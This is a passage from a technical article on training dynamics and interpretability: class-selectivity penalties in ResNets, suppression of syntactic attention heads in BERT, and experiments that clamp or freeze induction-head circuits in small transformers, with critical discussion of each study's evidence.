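The mean is over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks from 20 random seeds at each setting.

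With ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), penalizing selectivity at α = −1 lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Beyond α = −3.5, stronger penalties increasingly reduced accuracy. With ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity 2.5-fold without reducing accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss of around 2%. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

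A network might avoid the penalty by spreading its class selectivity over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most class-selective combinations they could find. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty suppressed selectivity rather than just hiding it.

So these networks can reach good accuracy without much selectivity, as the three-weight network can without *a*. In an ordinary run, the gradient may still favor selectivity, just as it increased *ab* in that network.

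### A peak in the first epochs

Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, then studied timing. A ResNet-50 has an initial layer followed by four modules, which they number 4 to 7. Inside each module, skip connections add a block's input to its output, much as in a transformer's residual stream. The researchers trained the network for 90 epochs and computed the index at every epoch.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6 it then fell quickly for three to five epochs before settling slowly towards a lower level, while in module 7 it stayed high. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the rise is visible by the 2,000th batch, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch.

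To measure how much the network relied on class-selective neurons, Ranadive and colleagues repeated the deletions at successive epochs, rescaling accuracy to compare the network early in training, when it was less accurate, with the network late in training. Deleting the most selective neurons first did more damage early in training than late. The trend was strong in module 6, present in module 4 and unclear in module 5. Deleting neurons in random order did about the same damage throughout training.

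But at every epoch, including the peak, deleting random neurons did more harm than deleting these modules' most selective ones, though the size of the gap changed over training. Also, the most selective neurons in epoch 1 may not be the most selective in epoch 90, so the curve follows whichever neurons are most selective at the time. Crosscoders address this problem of identity in language models.

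### The same penalty at different times

In the main experiment, the researchers penalized selectivity in modules 4 to 6 with α = −20, using five seeds per condition. They compared starting the penalty at epoch 0, when the network is untrained, with starting it at epoch 5, after the peak. Further runs varied when the penalty started and ended. The researchers plot the accuracies but do not tabulate them, so the results below are described in words.

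| When the penalty applies | Accuracy compared with an unpenalized network |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onwards | Significantly lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 5 onwards | Almost the same |
| From any of epochs 1 to 4 onwards | Similar |
| During the first four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

The harm from suppressing class selectivity early depends on the strength of the penalty, α. At α = −1, the starting epoch made little difference. At −5, the network penalized from epoch 0 did worse than the one penalized from epoch 5, and at −10 and −20 it did much worse. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse with the earlier start at −20.

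A network can learn without the usual early peak in class selectivity, though it starts slowly. In the last row of the table, a network penalized during its first four epochs, which cover most of that peak, still caught up. Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that selectivity early in training is critical to learning is therefore too strong. The network seems to need some period free of the strong penalty, but this can be either the first epoch or a later period. In BERT, a brief early suppression of syntax-following heads even improves the model.

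This has two possible explanations. Selectivity may rise late, once the penalty ends, and serve its function then. Or it may have no function, and the strong penalty may just keep an untrained network from starting to learn. Tracking selectivity after the penalty ends would help distinguish the two, since it would be strong evidence against the first if the network recovered without a delayed peak in selectivity.

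### Lost selectivity or a disturbed start

The size of the penalty makes the second reading quite plausible. At α = −20, lowering the mean index by 0.1 lowers the total loss by 2. To get the same reduction from classification, the network would have to multiply the probability it gives the right class by about 7.4. An untrained network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of only 6.9. The easiest way to lower the total loss may be to make each neuron respond the same way to every image, but such neurons carry little information. After an epoch of ordinary training, the network has some accuracy, so making its neurons respond this way would raise the classification loss.

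Early training is also known to be sensitive in other ways. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists several changes that happen within the first iterations or epochs, including a critical period. Ranadive and colleagues cite Golatkar and others, who found that some standard forms of regularization matter early in training but make little difference if added or removed later. So if suppressing something hurts only early in training, that is weak evidence that it was useful.

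The results of rewarding selectivity are inconclusive. Ranadive and colleagues tried values of α from +1 to +20 during the first four epochs, and the smaller values during a single epoch, and performance suffered every time. They infer that an ordinary network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity, but a general disturbance would also do harm whether selectivity was rewarded or penalized. However, α = +1 did harm while a constant α = −1 did almost none, so direction seems to matter as well as strength. This comparison is confounded because the +1 runs included module 7 and the −1 runs did not.

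Leavitt and Morcos recomputed the penalty's selectivity index on each training batch. Their Tiny ImageNet batches held 4,096 images from 200 classes, or about 20 per class. The ImageNet batches held 256 images from 1,000 classes, so a random batch covered about 226 classes, most of them with a single image. If Ranadive and colleagues computed the penalty in the same way, it discouraged a neuron from responding strongly to any one image, which is a far broader restriction than a limit on class selectivity.

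A good control would shuffle the class labels before computing the penalty and leave everything else alone. If the shuffled penalty did as much harm from epoch 0, the loss of class selectivity could not be the explanation. (With batches of 256 it might well do as much, which is rather the point.)

The 2020 and 2023 results conflict less than they appear to once the strength of the penalty on selectivity is taken into account. In both, a weak penalty from the start is harmless or helpful, and a strong one from the start hurts performance, in ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The new finding is that ResNet-50 tolerates the strong penalty if it is applied late. The CIFAR-10 result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that early selectivity is essential, since ResNet20 lost only about 2% with almost no selectivity throughout training. Perhaps classifying only ten classes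 doesn't require whatever early selectivity provides.

### Are the late neurons vestiges?

Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network a vestige of the early peak. Subject to the reservations above, the ablations and the timed penalty give some support to the idea that these neurons were useful early in training.

There is less evidence that their late selectivity is left over from the early peak, and results from the smaller networks in the same paper weigh against it. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the early rise appears only in modules 6 and 7. Modules 4 and 5 settle at an index of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in all three networks, even though they peak early only in ResNet-50. If their late selectivity in ResNet-50 were left over from that peak, the two smaller networks should end up with less selectivity in those modules. Module 6's late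 selectivity could still be left over from its early peak, since it peaks in all three networks and settles at about 0.4.

An index of 0.2 to 0.3 indicates little selectivity. At 0.25, the class that activates a neuron most produces only 1.67 times the average activation of the other classes. And because μmax is the largest of 1,000 averages, it will be well above the mean of the rest even for a neuron with no special class. Suppose a neuron's class averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of their mean. The largest of 1,000 will typically be about 65% above the mean, which gives an index of 0.24. Some of the supposed vestige may therefore come from taking the maximum of so many averages.

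A vestige should also not return once its cause is gone. The runs that applied a penalty only in the first four epochs could test this. If modules 4 to 6 ended up as selective as in an ordinary run, without first going through a delayed peak, then something in later training must produce the late selectivity.

No other group seems to have replicated the timed-penalty experiment, and the original covers only ResNets trained on ImageNet. The closest recent work, *IRIS* (2026), is observational. It follows neurons that respond to edges at particular angles through the public checkpoints of a large vision transformer, and compares them with those of an untrained network. The earliest layers acquire this selectivity very early in training, while deep layers lose it gradually over the epochs. Selectivity for angle is a different property from class selectivity and declines more slowly, but any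 claim that a property is a leftover needs the same comparison with an untrained network.

### A shortcut through a nearly linear network

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early layers become class-selective because a ResNet-50 is close to linear when training begins. Later layers then change their input little, so a crude class signal in module 4 can reach the output almost intact. This signal serves as a shortcut until the later layers develop better features.

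Their evidence is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers by which images each represents as similar. In six networks, the CKA similarity between module 4 and the later layers was high in the first few epochs and then dropped. This fits the suggestion, but CKA doesn't measure linearity. Two layers score high if the second barely changes the output of the first, which skip connections make more likely. A linear layer can also score low if it stretches some directions much more than others.

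If the suggestion is right, the early neurons could still have either of two histories, and the researchers describe both. They write that all layers "jointly learn class-selective features", and also that later layers are "piggy-backing" on the features of early ones. If the layers learn jointly, the gradient that shapes module 4 depends from the start on how later layers use its class signal, and the selectivity is adaptive. But random filters already respond somewhat more to some classes than to others. Later layers could start by using these accidental differences, and the gradient would strengthen them only afterwards. The selectivity would then be co-opted at first, with a later adaptive part, like the weight *a* in the two-weight network.

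We would expect high similarity between layers in both cases. The penalty can't distinguish them either, because it removes the selectivity itself. An experimenter would need to block the use of that selectivity instead, for example by removing the class-separating directions from module 4's output during the first epoch, and then check whether module 4 still becomes selective. Dating could also help, but only with several rounds of ablation within the first epoch, when selectivity rises.

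## Syntax-following attention heads in BERT: suppression by a penalty

Researchers have also used a penalty to keep the language model BERT from developing attention heads that follow grammar. BERT is a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. When BERT fills in "builds" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head puts its highest weight on the subject, "bird", and another on the object, "nests".

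Linguists draw such links as a tree in which every word but one has a single parent. "Ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" depends on "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call the heads' tendency to specialize in these links syntactic attention structure. They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). For each word i, a head's guess at the parent is the word j with the largest value of

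max(α_ij, α_ji)

where α_ij is the attention weight from i to j. The researchers pick the most accurate head for each type of link, and UAS is the share of words whose parent these heads guess correctly.

A head can raise its UAS by tracking position as well as grammar. The parent of "the" is the next word 51.7% of the time, according to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), so a head that always looks one word ahead does fairly well on that link. Chen and colleagues do not subtract this kind of baseline.

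### Evidence from finished models

Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed relative position. The best head for direct objects was right 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best fixed position. For subjects, the figures were 58.5% and 45.5%. No single head did well across all grammatical relations, and the best scored 34.5% against a baseline of 26.3%. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) also found heads that tracked particular relations but none that did well on all of them.

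The early causal evidence comes from translation models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave every head an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. In the part of an English–Russian model that reads the source sentence, closing 38 of 48 heads lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points from about 30. The heads that tracked grammar or position stayed open longest. When few heads remained, some positional heads began tracking grammar too, so a function can move from one head to another.

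Voita and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. A model pruned from 144 heads to 26 scored 28.90, while a new model with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. Heads that the finished model doesn't need may therefore have helped it learn, although the pruned model also had extra training.

A more recent test on a finished model found a modest effect. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four GPT-2 heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. In fragments such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed". The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means that the model continues as if the flower were the subject and 0 as if the bed were. Only one of two measures showed a reliably larger effect than redirecting random heads did. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information is also available elsewhere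 in the network, or that the heads are vestiges of an earlier stage of training. They could not check the second idea because GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints. Other heads may matter more. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three heads in the one-billion-parameter Pythia improved or maintained its accuracy on one family of grammatical constructions.

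### No correlation across 25 models

If the structure produces grammatical ability, one might expect models with more of it to do better on grammar. Chen and colleagues checked this in 25 public BERT models trained from different seeds. They used BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". A model gets a pair right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

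UAS correlated with neither the loss nor BLiMP accuracy, and the scatter plots show no pattern. The paper also gives R² values of −2,821 and −317, but an ordinary linear fit can't produce these, so they don't measure the strength of a correlation. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar null result for probes, whose success at recovering sentence structure doesn't explain the BLiMP accuracy of different models.

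This is weaker evidence against the structure than it looks, because all 25 models may have plenty of it. Saphra, a co-author of the BERT study, notes that different seeds may not vary the structure enough to affect behaviour. Similarly, the two-weight network's loss ends at zero whether *a* starts at 0.1 or 0.5, so *a* doesn't correlate with the loss, even though the network fails without *a*.

### Structure first, grammar second

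Chen and colleagues then trained BERT themselves from three seeds and followed each measure through training. They dated the onset of a change in a measure f as the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is where the curve turns upwards most sharply. UAS shot up about 20,000 steps into training, and almost all of the structure emerged in a brief window. The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS levelled off while the loss was still falling, and only then did BLiMP accuracy take off.

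Accuracy can make a smooth improvement look sudden, so the researchers repeated the analysis with continuous measures. They used the attention weight on the correct word instead of UAS, and the relative probability of the acceptable sentence instead of BLiMP accuracy. Both still changed abruptly. The jumps also remained when the researchers plotted progress against how far the weights had moved, so temporarily larger optimizer steps do not explain them.

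The same order appears in other models, though less clearly. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that UAS jumps in Pythia models at around 512 million tokens and that BLiMP accuracy rises right after. In their own small GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy began to climb at 4 million tokens, paused between 32 and 64 million as the structure formed, and then climbed again. Some of the ability BLiMP measures therefore came before the structure.

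The BLiMP average also hides a lot of variation among tasks. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) found that accuracy on some grammatical phenomena follows a U-shaped or erratic course during training. In BERT, accuracy on a few of the BLiMP tasks fell when the structure appeared.

### The penalty and its results

To interfere with the structure, Chen and colleagues gave each pair of grammatically linked words a score:

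γ_ij = (largest α_ij in any head) + (largest α_ji in any head)

They then trained on

loss = masked-word loss + λ × Σ γ_ij, summed over all linked pairs

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The links came from an automatic parser. Because γ uses the largest weight in any of the 144 heads, shifting the same attention to another head doesn't reduce the penalty. Even with λ at only 0.001, as in the runs with temporary suppression, the penalty can be sizable. Each γ can reach 2, so a 512-token passage with 400 links could incur a penalty of up to 0.8, against a masked-word loss of about 1.8.

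The table gives averages over three seeds. The losses leave out the penalty term.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

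A loss of 1.77 corresponds to giving the hidden token a typical probability of 17%. Constant suppression lowers this to 13% and constant promotion to 9%. Promotion sped up the early part of training, but the ordinary network ended with a much lower loss.

The suppressed model's lasting deficit seems to be mostly in grammar rather than a general effect of undertraining, though three seeds aren't enough to be conclusive. Its loss after 300,000 steps (1.76) almost equals that of the ordinary model after 100,000 (1.77), so we can compare the two at equal loss. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, the suppressed model scores 0.62 and the ordinary one 0.74, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.02. On GLUE, a set of general language tasks, they score 0.73 and 0.74.

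BLiMP accuracy showed no sign of a delayed recovery by 300,000 steps and was, if anything, lower then than at 100,000, although Barez and colleagues write that suppression delays the grammatical ability. Aoyama and Wilcox applied a version of the penalty, at two strengths, to two-layer GPT-2 models. The stronger penalty almost entirely kept UAS from rising and lowered BLiMP accuracy more than the weaker one did.

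### A competing strategy near step 6,000

The suppressed network's loss curve also bends sharply, at around step 6,000, well before the ordinary network's steep drop. Chen and colleagues infer that the network has found an alternative strategy. To identify it, they cut passages of different lengths from documents, hid one token in each and measured the probability the network gave to that token. The suppressed network improved first on the longest passages and then on progressively shorter ones. It seems to have learned to use the general content of a passage before it learned to use the words next to the hidden token. The ordinary network improved at all lengths at about the same time, although its checkpoints were further apart at that stage and could have missed a similar order of improvement.

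The researchers believe that this strategy competes with the syntactic structure in ordinary training too. They tested the idea by switching the penalty off at different times:

- After brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner than in an ordinary run, and its rise was larger.
- Longer suppression made the rise later and weaker, until it disappeared altogether.
- Switching the penalty off close to step 6,000 gave the worst models of all, worse than switching it off later.

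A network released from the penalty late had less time to train without it, which could explain a poor result at step 100,000. To control for this, the researchers also compared all the networks 50,000 steps after release, and the overall pattern was the same.

Competition would explain why the structure fails to recover. In the three-weight network, the route *ab* normally ends up with 0.26 of the task. If we hold *b* at 0 until the rival route *c* has reached 0.9 and then release *b*, *ab* ends up with only 0.02, because little error is left to drive its growth. In BERT, the alternative can't be a full substitute, since the networks that never acquired the structure had a clearly higher loss than the ordinary network.

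The benefit of brief suppression is weaker evidence for competition. The advantage in loss at 100,000 steps is 0.02, and each of the two averages has a standard error of 0.01. Chen and colleagues chose to release the penalty at 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps among the release times they tried, and picking the best of several runs exaggerates an advantage. By 300,000 steps the losses were equal.

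The paper is inconsistent about how permanent the effects are. It describes the alternative strategy's onset as the end of a critical period for learning the structure, but an appendix says the network learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as the penalty allows it. The second description fits only the networks that were suppressed briefly.

### Missing specialists or missing information

Something other than the loss of specialized heads could cause the penalty's effects. The penalty discourages every head from attending strongly to a word's grammatical neighbours, which are often the most useful words for predicting a masked word. A network that can't attend to them properly might do badly at grammar whether or not specialized heads matter.

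The penalty blocks a focused look-up from one word to its neighbour, and a specialist head is one way of performing that look-up. Information can still pass between the two words in other ways. If all 144 heads put a weight of 0.05 on the same neighbour, the total is 7.2, but the largest weight is 0.05. Information can also travel through a third word.

The penalty seems to have changed more than grammar. Grammatical neighbours tend to be close together, so the network can lower the penalty by attending less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues found that distance predicted attention less well in the suppressed network and that the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The brief suppression also ended at step 3,000, about 17,000 steps before UAS rises abruptly in an ordinary run. There is hardly any syntactic structure to suppress that early, so the penalty's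 effects must come from changing something that develops earlier, perhaps simple attention to adjacent words.

In reply to the general worry, Chen and colleagues say they aimed the penalty as narrowly as they could, but accept that the cause may be a pattern closely associated with the structure rather than the structure itself. They also point out that when they shifted the structure's onset, the rise in BLiMP accuracy still came after it. This is good evidence that the structure and the rise are connected. It doesn't show whether the rise comes from specialization or from restored access to the neighbours, because switching off the penalty allows both at once.

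Promotion is more informative here, since it doesn't discourage attention to the neighbours. It made both the structure and grammatical ability appear earlier. But the reward depends on the parser's output, so it directly trains the network on which words belong together. The early grammatical ability could come from this extra training.

In networks released late from the penalty, the abrupt rise in UAS never occurs, even though nothing discourages the heads from attending to grammatical neighbours any longer. Temporarily blocking information can't fully explain this. The network must have learned something during suppression that reduced the later pressure to form the structure.

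Chen and colleagues report no run with a matched control penalty on attention between words that are equally far apart but not grammatically linked. If that penalty lowered BLiMP accuracy as much, poor access to nearby words would be the better explanation. Comparing scores within BLiMP would be another check. The original penalty applies to attention between a subject and its verb, which are linked, but not between "patients" and "themselves" in "These patients do respect themselves", where both words depend on "respect". If blocking direct attention between words explains the deficit, suppression should damage subject–verb agreement more than the choice between "themselves" and "himself".

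### Needed for grammar, selected for prediction

Even if the structure is necessary for the later grammatical ability, that doesn't show that training built the structure because of that ability. Gradient descent can't build a component for a later use, and BLiMP accuracy rises sharply only after the structure has formed.

The loss, however, starts to fall steeply just as the structure appears. Promoting the structure improves the loss early on, and suppressing it removes the steep drop. The simplest reading is that training selected these heads because they helped predict hidden words, and that parts of the network learned later used them for the finer grammatical distinctions that BLiMP tests. The heads would then be adaptive for predicting words and co-opted for those distinctions.

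Experiments on small transformers trained on artificial tasks give some support to the first half of this reading. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that attention in these models starts moving towards the useful pattern before the loss drops, and that pushing attention towards or away from that pattern changes how soon the loss drops. In BERT, however, much changes around step 20,000. Prediction improves for both short and long passages, and most of the GLUE scores jump. The syntactic heads may have caused only part of the drop in the loss, or they may have formed alongside whatever caused it.

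In the promoted network, pushing the structure beyond its natural level raised the loss by 0.62 at 100,000 steps and left BLiMP accuracy unchanged, so more of the structure does not always lower the loss. An ordinary network therefore seems to settle at an amount that suits word prediction as a whole, as we would expect if prediction had selected the heads.

The co-option half of the reading is less certain, because the two benefits overlap. If training hides "themselves" in the sentence about the patients, the network has to make the same choice that BLiMP tests. Training can reinforce a small rise in the probability of "themselves" long before the network gets most such pairs right. Grammar could therefore have contributed to the selection of the heads from the beginning, even though the benefit appeared in BLiMP scores only later.

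To decide between these histories, an experimenter would need to divide the loss drop by type of word. Chen and colleagues divided it by length of context, which doesn't show how much of the improvement came from words whose form depends on grammar. An experimenter could also retrain BERT with those words left out of the loss. If the heads still appeared at the same point in training, the benefit for grammatical choices could not have selected them.

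## Small transformers trained with parts held fixed

A penalty like the one on BERT discourages a property, but the network can still learn a way around the penalty. In small transformers, researchers can intervene more directly by clamping a head's activations to chosen values throughout training, or by freezing some of the weights. They then see what the rest of the network learns. Much of this work concerns the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads in language models form in the same narrow window of training in which the models get much better at using their context.

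### The induction circuit

Suppose a network reads the sequence A 0 B 1 A, in which each letter is an item and the digit after it is its label. The network has to supply the label for the last A, which is 0. An attention head decides how much position i should attend to position j by computing

score_ij = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) / √d

Here h_i and h_j are the residual stream at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and d is the length of the vectors they produce. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. A third matrix, W_V, determines what the head carries over from the positions it attends to.

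One head can't solve the task, because the stream at 0 holds nothing about A at first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason that the circuit needs two layers:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token forward. The stream at 0 now also records that A came before it, and the stream at 1 records that B did.
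2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the last A with these records, finds the match at 0 and copies the label 0 to the output.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained transformers on this task with images as the items in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each sequence has two labelled images followed by a query image of the same class as one of them. The labels come from a set of five and change at random between sequences, so the network can't memorize which label belongs to which class. The transformers have two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks.

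Early in training, accuracy is about 50%, because the network has learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which is right. The loss then drops suddenly, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. At the same time, second-layer heads begin to attend more to the right label than to the wrong one. Singh and colleagues call the difference between these two attention weights the head's induction strength.

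### Eight heads where one is enough

All eight second-layer heads acquire some induction strength. Head 3 acquires it first and ends up the strongest. Deleting Head 3 from the finished network lowers accuracy by about 1%, and deleting any other single head has almost no effect. These single deletions understate what the other seven heads can do. When Singh and colleagues deleted all the heads except one, the network scored 98% with only Head 3 and 75% with only Head 2, compared with 50% for choosing between the two labels at random. The seven weaker heads together also scored about 98% without Head 3.

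The researchers then trained the network from scratch once for each second-layer head, with only that head active in the layer and the same initial weights each time. The network learned the task almost perfectly in every run, but the sudden drop came later than in the full network. So the extra heads speed up learning, but the network can learn the task without them.

Parallel copies of the two-weight network show how this can happen. Let the output be the sum of several products a·b, with every weight starting at 0.01. The total strength s of all the routes then follows

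ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

With one route, s starts at 0.0001 and reaches one half after 4.6 units of time. With eight routes, it starts at 0.0008 and reaches one half after 3.6 units. The eight weak routes reduce the error together, so none has to grow as far, although no route grows faster at a given level of error. At the end of training, each of the eight routes does an eighth of the task. Deleting one raises the loss by only 0.008, and deleting seven raises it by 0.383, even though a single route trained alone reaches zero loss.

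All eight routes in this example are adaptive, so a part can be both selected and unnecessary. The same is probably true of the extra induction heads, which gain strength while there is still error for them to reduce.

The example also produces a race if the starting values differ. A route whose two weights start twice as large ends with four times the share. Similarly, head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and was the strongest in the full network. Over five sets of initial weights, heads that learned faster alone tended to end up stronger in the full network, but the relationship was loose. Head 1 was the second strongest in the full network even though it was among the slowest alone, so the heads must also affect one another. An early lead may not last, either. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies transformers in which a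 fast strategy that relies on the context later gives way to one that training favors in the long run, and describes the two as competing and cooperating.

Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct Head 3's errors, and found mixed evidence. On the 1,553 training sequences that Head 3 alone gets wrong, the other heads also tend to do worse than usual, which suggests these sequences are just harder. But Head 3's copying errors fall mostly on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 copy those two almost without error.

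The first layer is redundant too. It has three previous-token heads, and each is enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to beat chance. The researchers identified the role of the other five first-layer heads by deleting heads while holding part of the second layer at its normal values. When they held the second-layer attention weights, deleting the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%, and deleting the other five lowered it to 34.27%. When they instead held the content that the second-layer heads carry, deleting the previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 69.87%, and deleting the other five left it at 99.32%. The previous-token heads therefore mainly determine which tokens the induction heads attend to, and the other five supply the content that the induction heads copy.

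### Clamping parts of the circuit to their finished form

Why does the loss drop suddenly? Singh and colleagues suspected that several parts of the circuit have to develop together, each being of little use without the others. A chain of three weights with output a·b·c·x and target x behaves this way. (Their own version uses three vectors.) The weight a moves according to

da/dt = (1 − abc)·bc

If all three weights start at 0.1, the initial gradient on each has a magnitude of only 0.01. The weights take 5 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.2, and in that time the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.492. They reach 0.9 after 9.5 units. With c clamped at its final value of 1, the other two reach 0.9 in 3.0 units. With b and c both clamped, a takes 2.2 units, and its error shrinks exponentially with no initial plateau.

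The researchers applied the same idea to the transformer, using the version with Head 3 as the only second-layer head. They supplied some steps of the circuit in finished form throughout training and watched how the network learned the rest:

- *The first layer.* For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, a perfect previous-token head would give the second layer A A 0 B A to match against. The researchers computed Head 3's attention from that sequence and let the head copy from the original one.
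- *Matching.* They fixed Head 3's attention at 1 on the right label and 0 everywhere else.
- *Copying.* They used Head 3's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output scores for those labels.

| Supplied in finished form | Left to learn | What happens to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Nearly the same |
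| The first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop: the first layer, matching and copying. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two, but copying also affects when the drop happens. Using more image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

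Clamping gives a different result from dating the same parts across checkpoints. The researchers also gave perfect matching to each saved checkpoint of an ordinary run, to see how good its copying was by then. Copying measured this way seemed to emerge suddenly, whereas copying trained with perfect matching improved smoothly from the start. The chain of weights explains the difference, because in an ordinary run the gradient on copying is multiplied by how well matching works, so copying can't improve until matching does. The date when a part emerges doesn't, on its own, show that it was held back by another part.

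These results suggest that each subcircuit forms because the others use it, but the clamps only show that supplying one part speeds up the rest. A stricter test would make the previous-token heads useless to the rest of the circuit and check whether they still form. The matching clamp nearly does this, because Head 3's attention no longer depends on anything in the first layer. Singh and colleagues report the loss for that run, but not what the first-layer heads learned to attend to. If previous-token heads still formed in that run, their use in matching could not be the reason.

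Clamps can also have unintended effects. Clamping all eight first-layer heads to the previous token slowed learning severely. The researchers suspect that this stopped some of the heads from helping with copying. In another run, they forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. With such a workaround, anyone who looked only at the final accuracy could miss a part's importance.

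### Finished weights from another network

Singh and colleagues also tried supplying a finished first layer by freezing its weights. They took the first layers of three fully trained networks, each initialized from a different seed, and put each one in a new network. They then trained only the second layer, whose initial weights came from one of the three seeds. All three first layers contained working previous-token heads, but the second layer learned much faster with the first layer trained from its own seed than with either of the other two.

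This is probably because a previous-token head can write information about the previous token into the residual stream along many different directions, and the initial weights influence which ones it uses. An induction head has to learn to read those directions. The loss may well have selected the previous-token heads for what they do, but the directions they use are partly an accident of initialization. An experiment that freezes weights copied from a trained model mixes the effects of the two, which is why the researchers clamped activations.

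### Frozen random layers

Freezing a component at its *starting* values tests how much of it training has to build. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all the attention and MLP layers at random values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. One task was a longer version of A 0 B 1 A, with up to 30 pairs. Each figure is the median accuracy of ten two-layer networks.

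| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a label | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

In the look-up task, the wide random network has the two attention patterns of an induction circuit. A first-layer head attends from each label to its item, and a second-layer head attends from the query to the right label. Zhong and Andreas explain that training the embeddings moves the activations into a small subspace where the random layers already perform the required computation. A wide random layer contains many such subspaces, which is consistent with the poor results at width 16.

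The method works less well when the network has to store many arbitrary facts. A fully trained network of width 128 memorized 80.5% of a list of 262,144 random associations, while one with random layers memorized 4.5%. On simple children's stories, the loss was 1.35 with full training and 2.64 with random layers, which correspond to typical next-token probabilities of 26% and 7%.

Dong, Noci and colleagues froze smaller parts in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025). Their Frozen-QK model keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. Frozen-MLP freezes the MLP blocks. In a third model, MixiT, each layer mixes the positions in fixed random proportions that don't depend on the input. In the table's multi-step task, the network must follow a chain of look-ups.

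| Model | Look-up, up to 30 pairs | Multi-step look-up | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.99% | 3.05 |
| Frozen-MLP | 100% | 99.89% | not reported |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 96.73% | 3.16 |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 48.58% | 4.08 |

Induction heads form in Frozen-QK even though W_Q and W_K never change. This is possible because attention scores also depend on h_i and h_j. Dong and colleagues point out that attention can change through either the matrices or these inputs. Here, training can change the embeddings, and in later layers also the output of earlier layers, until the random matrices produce the right scores.

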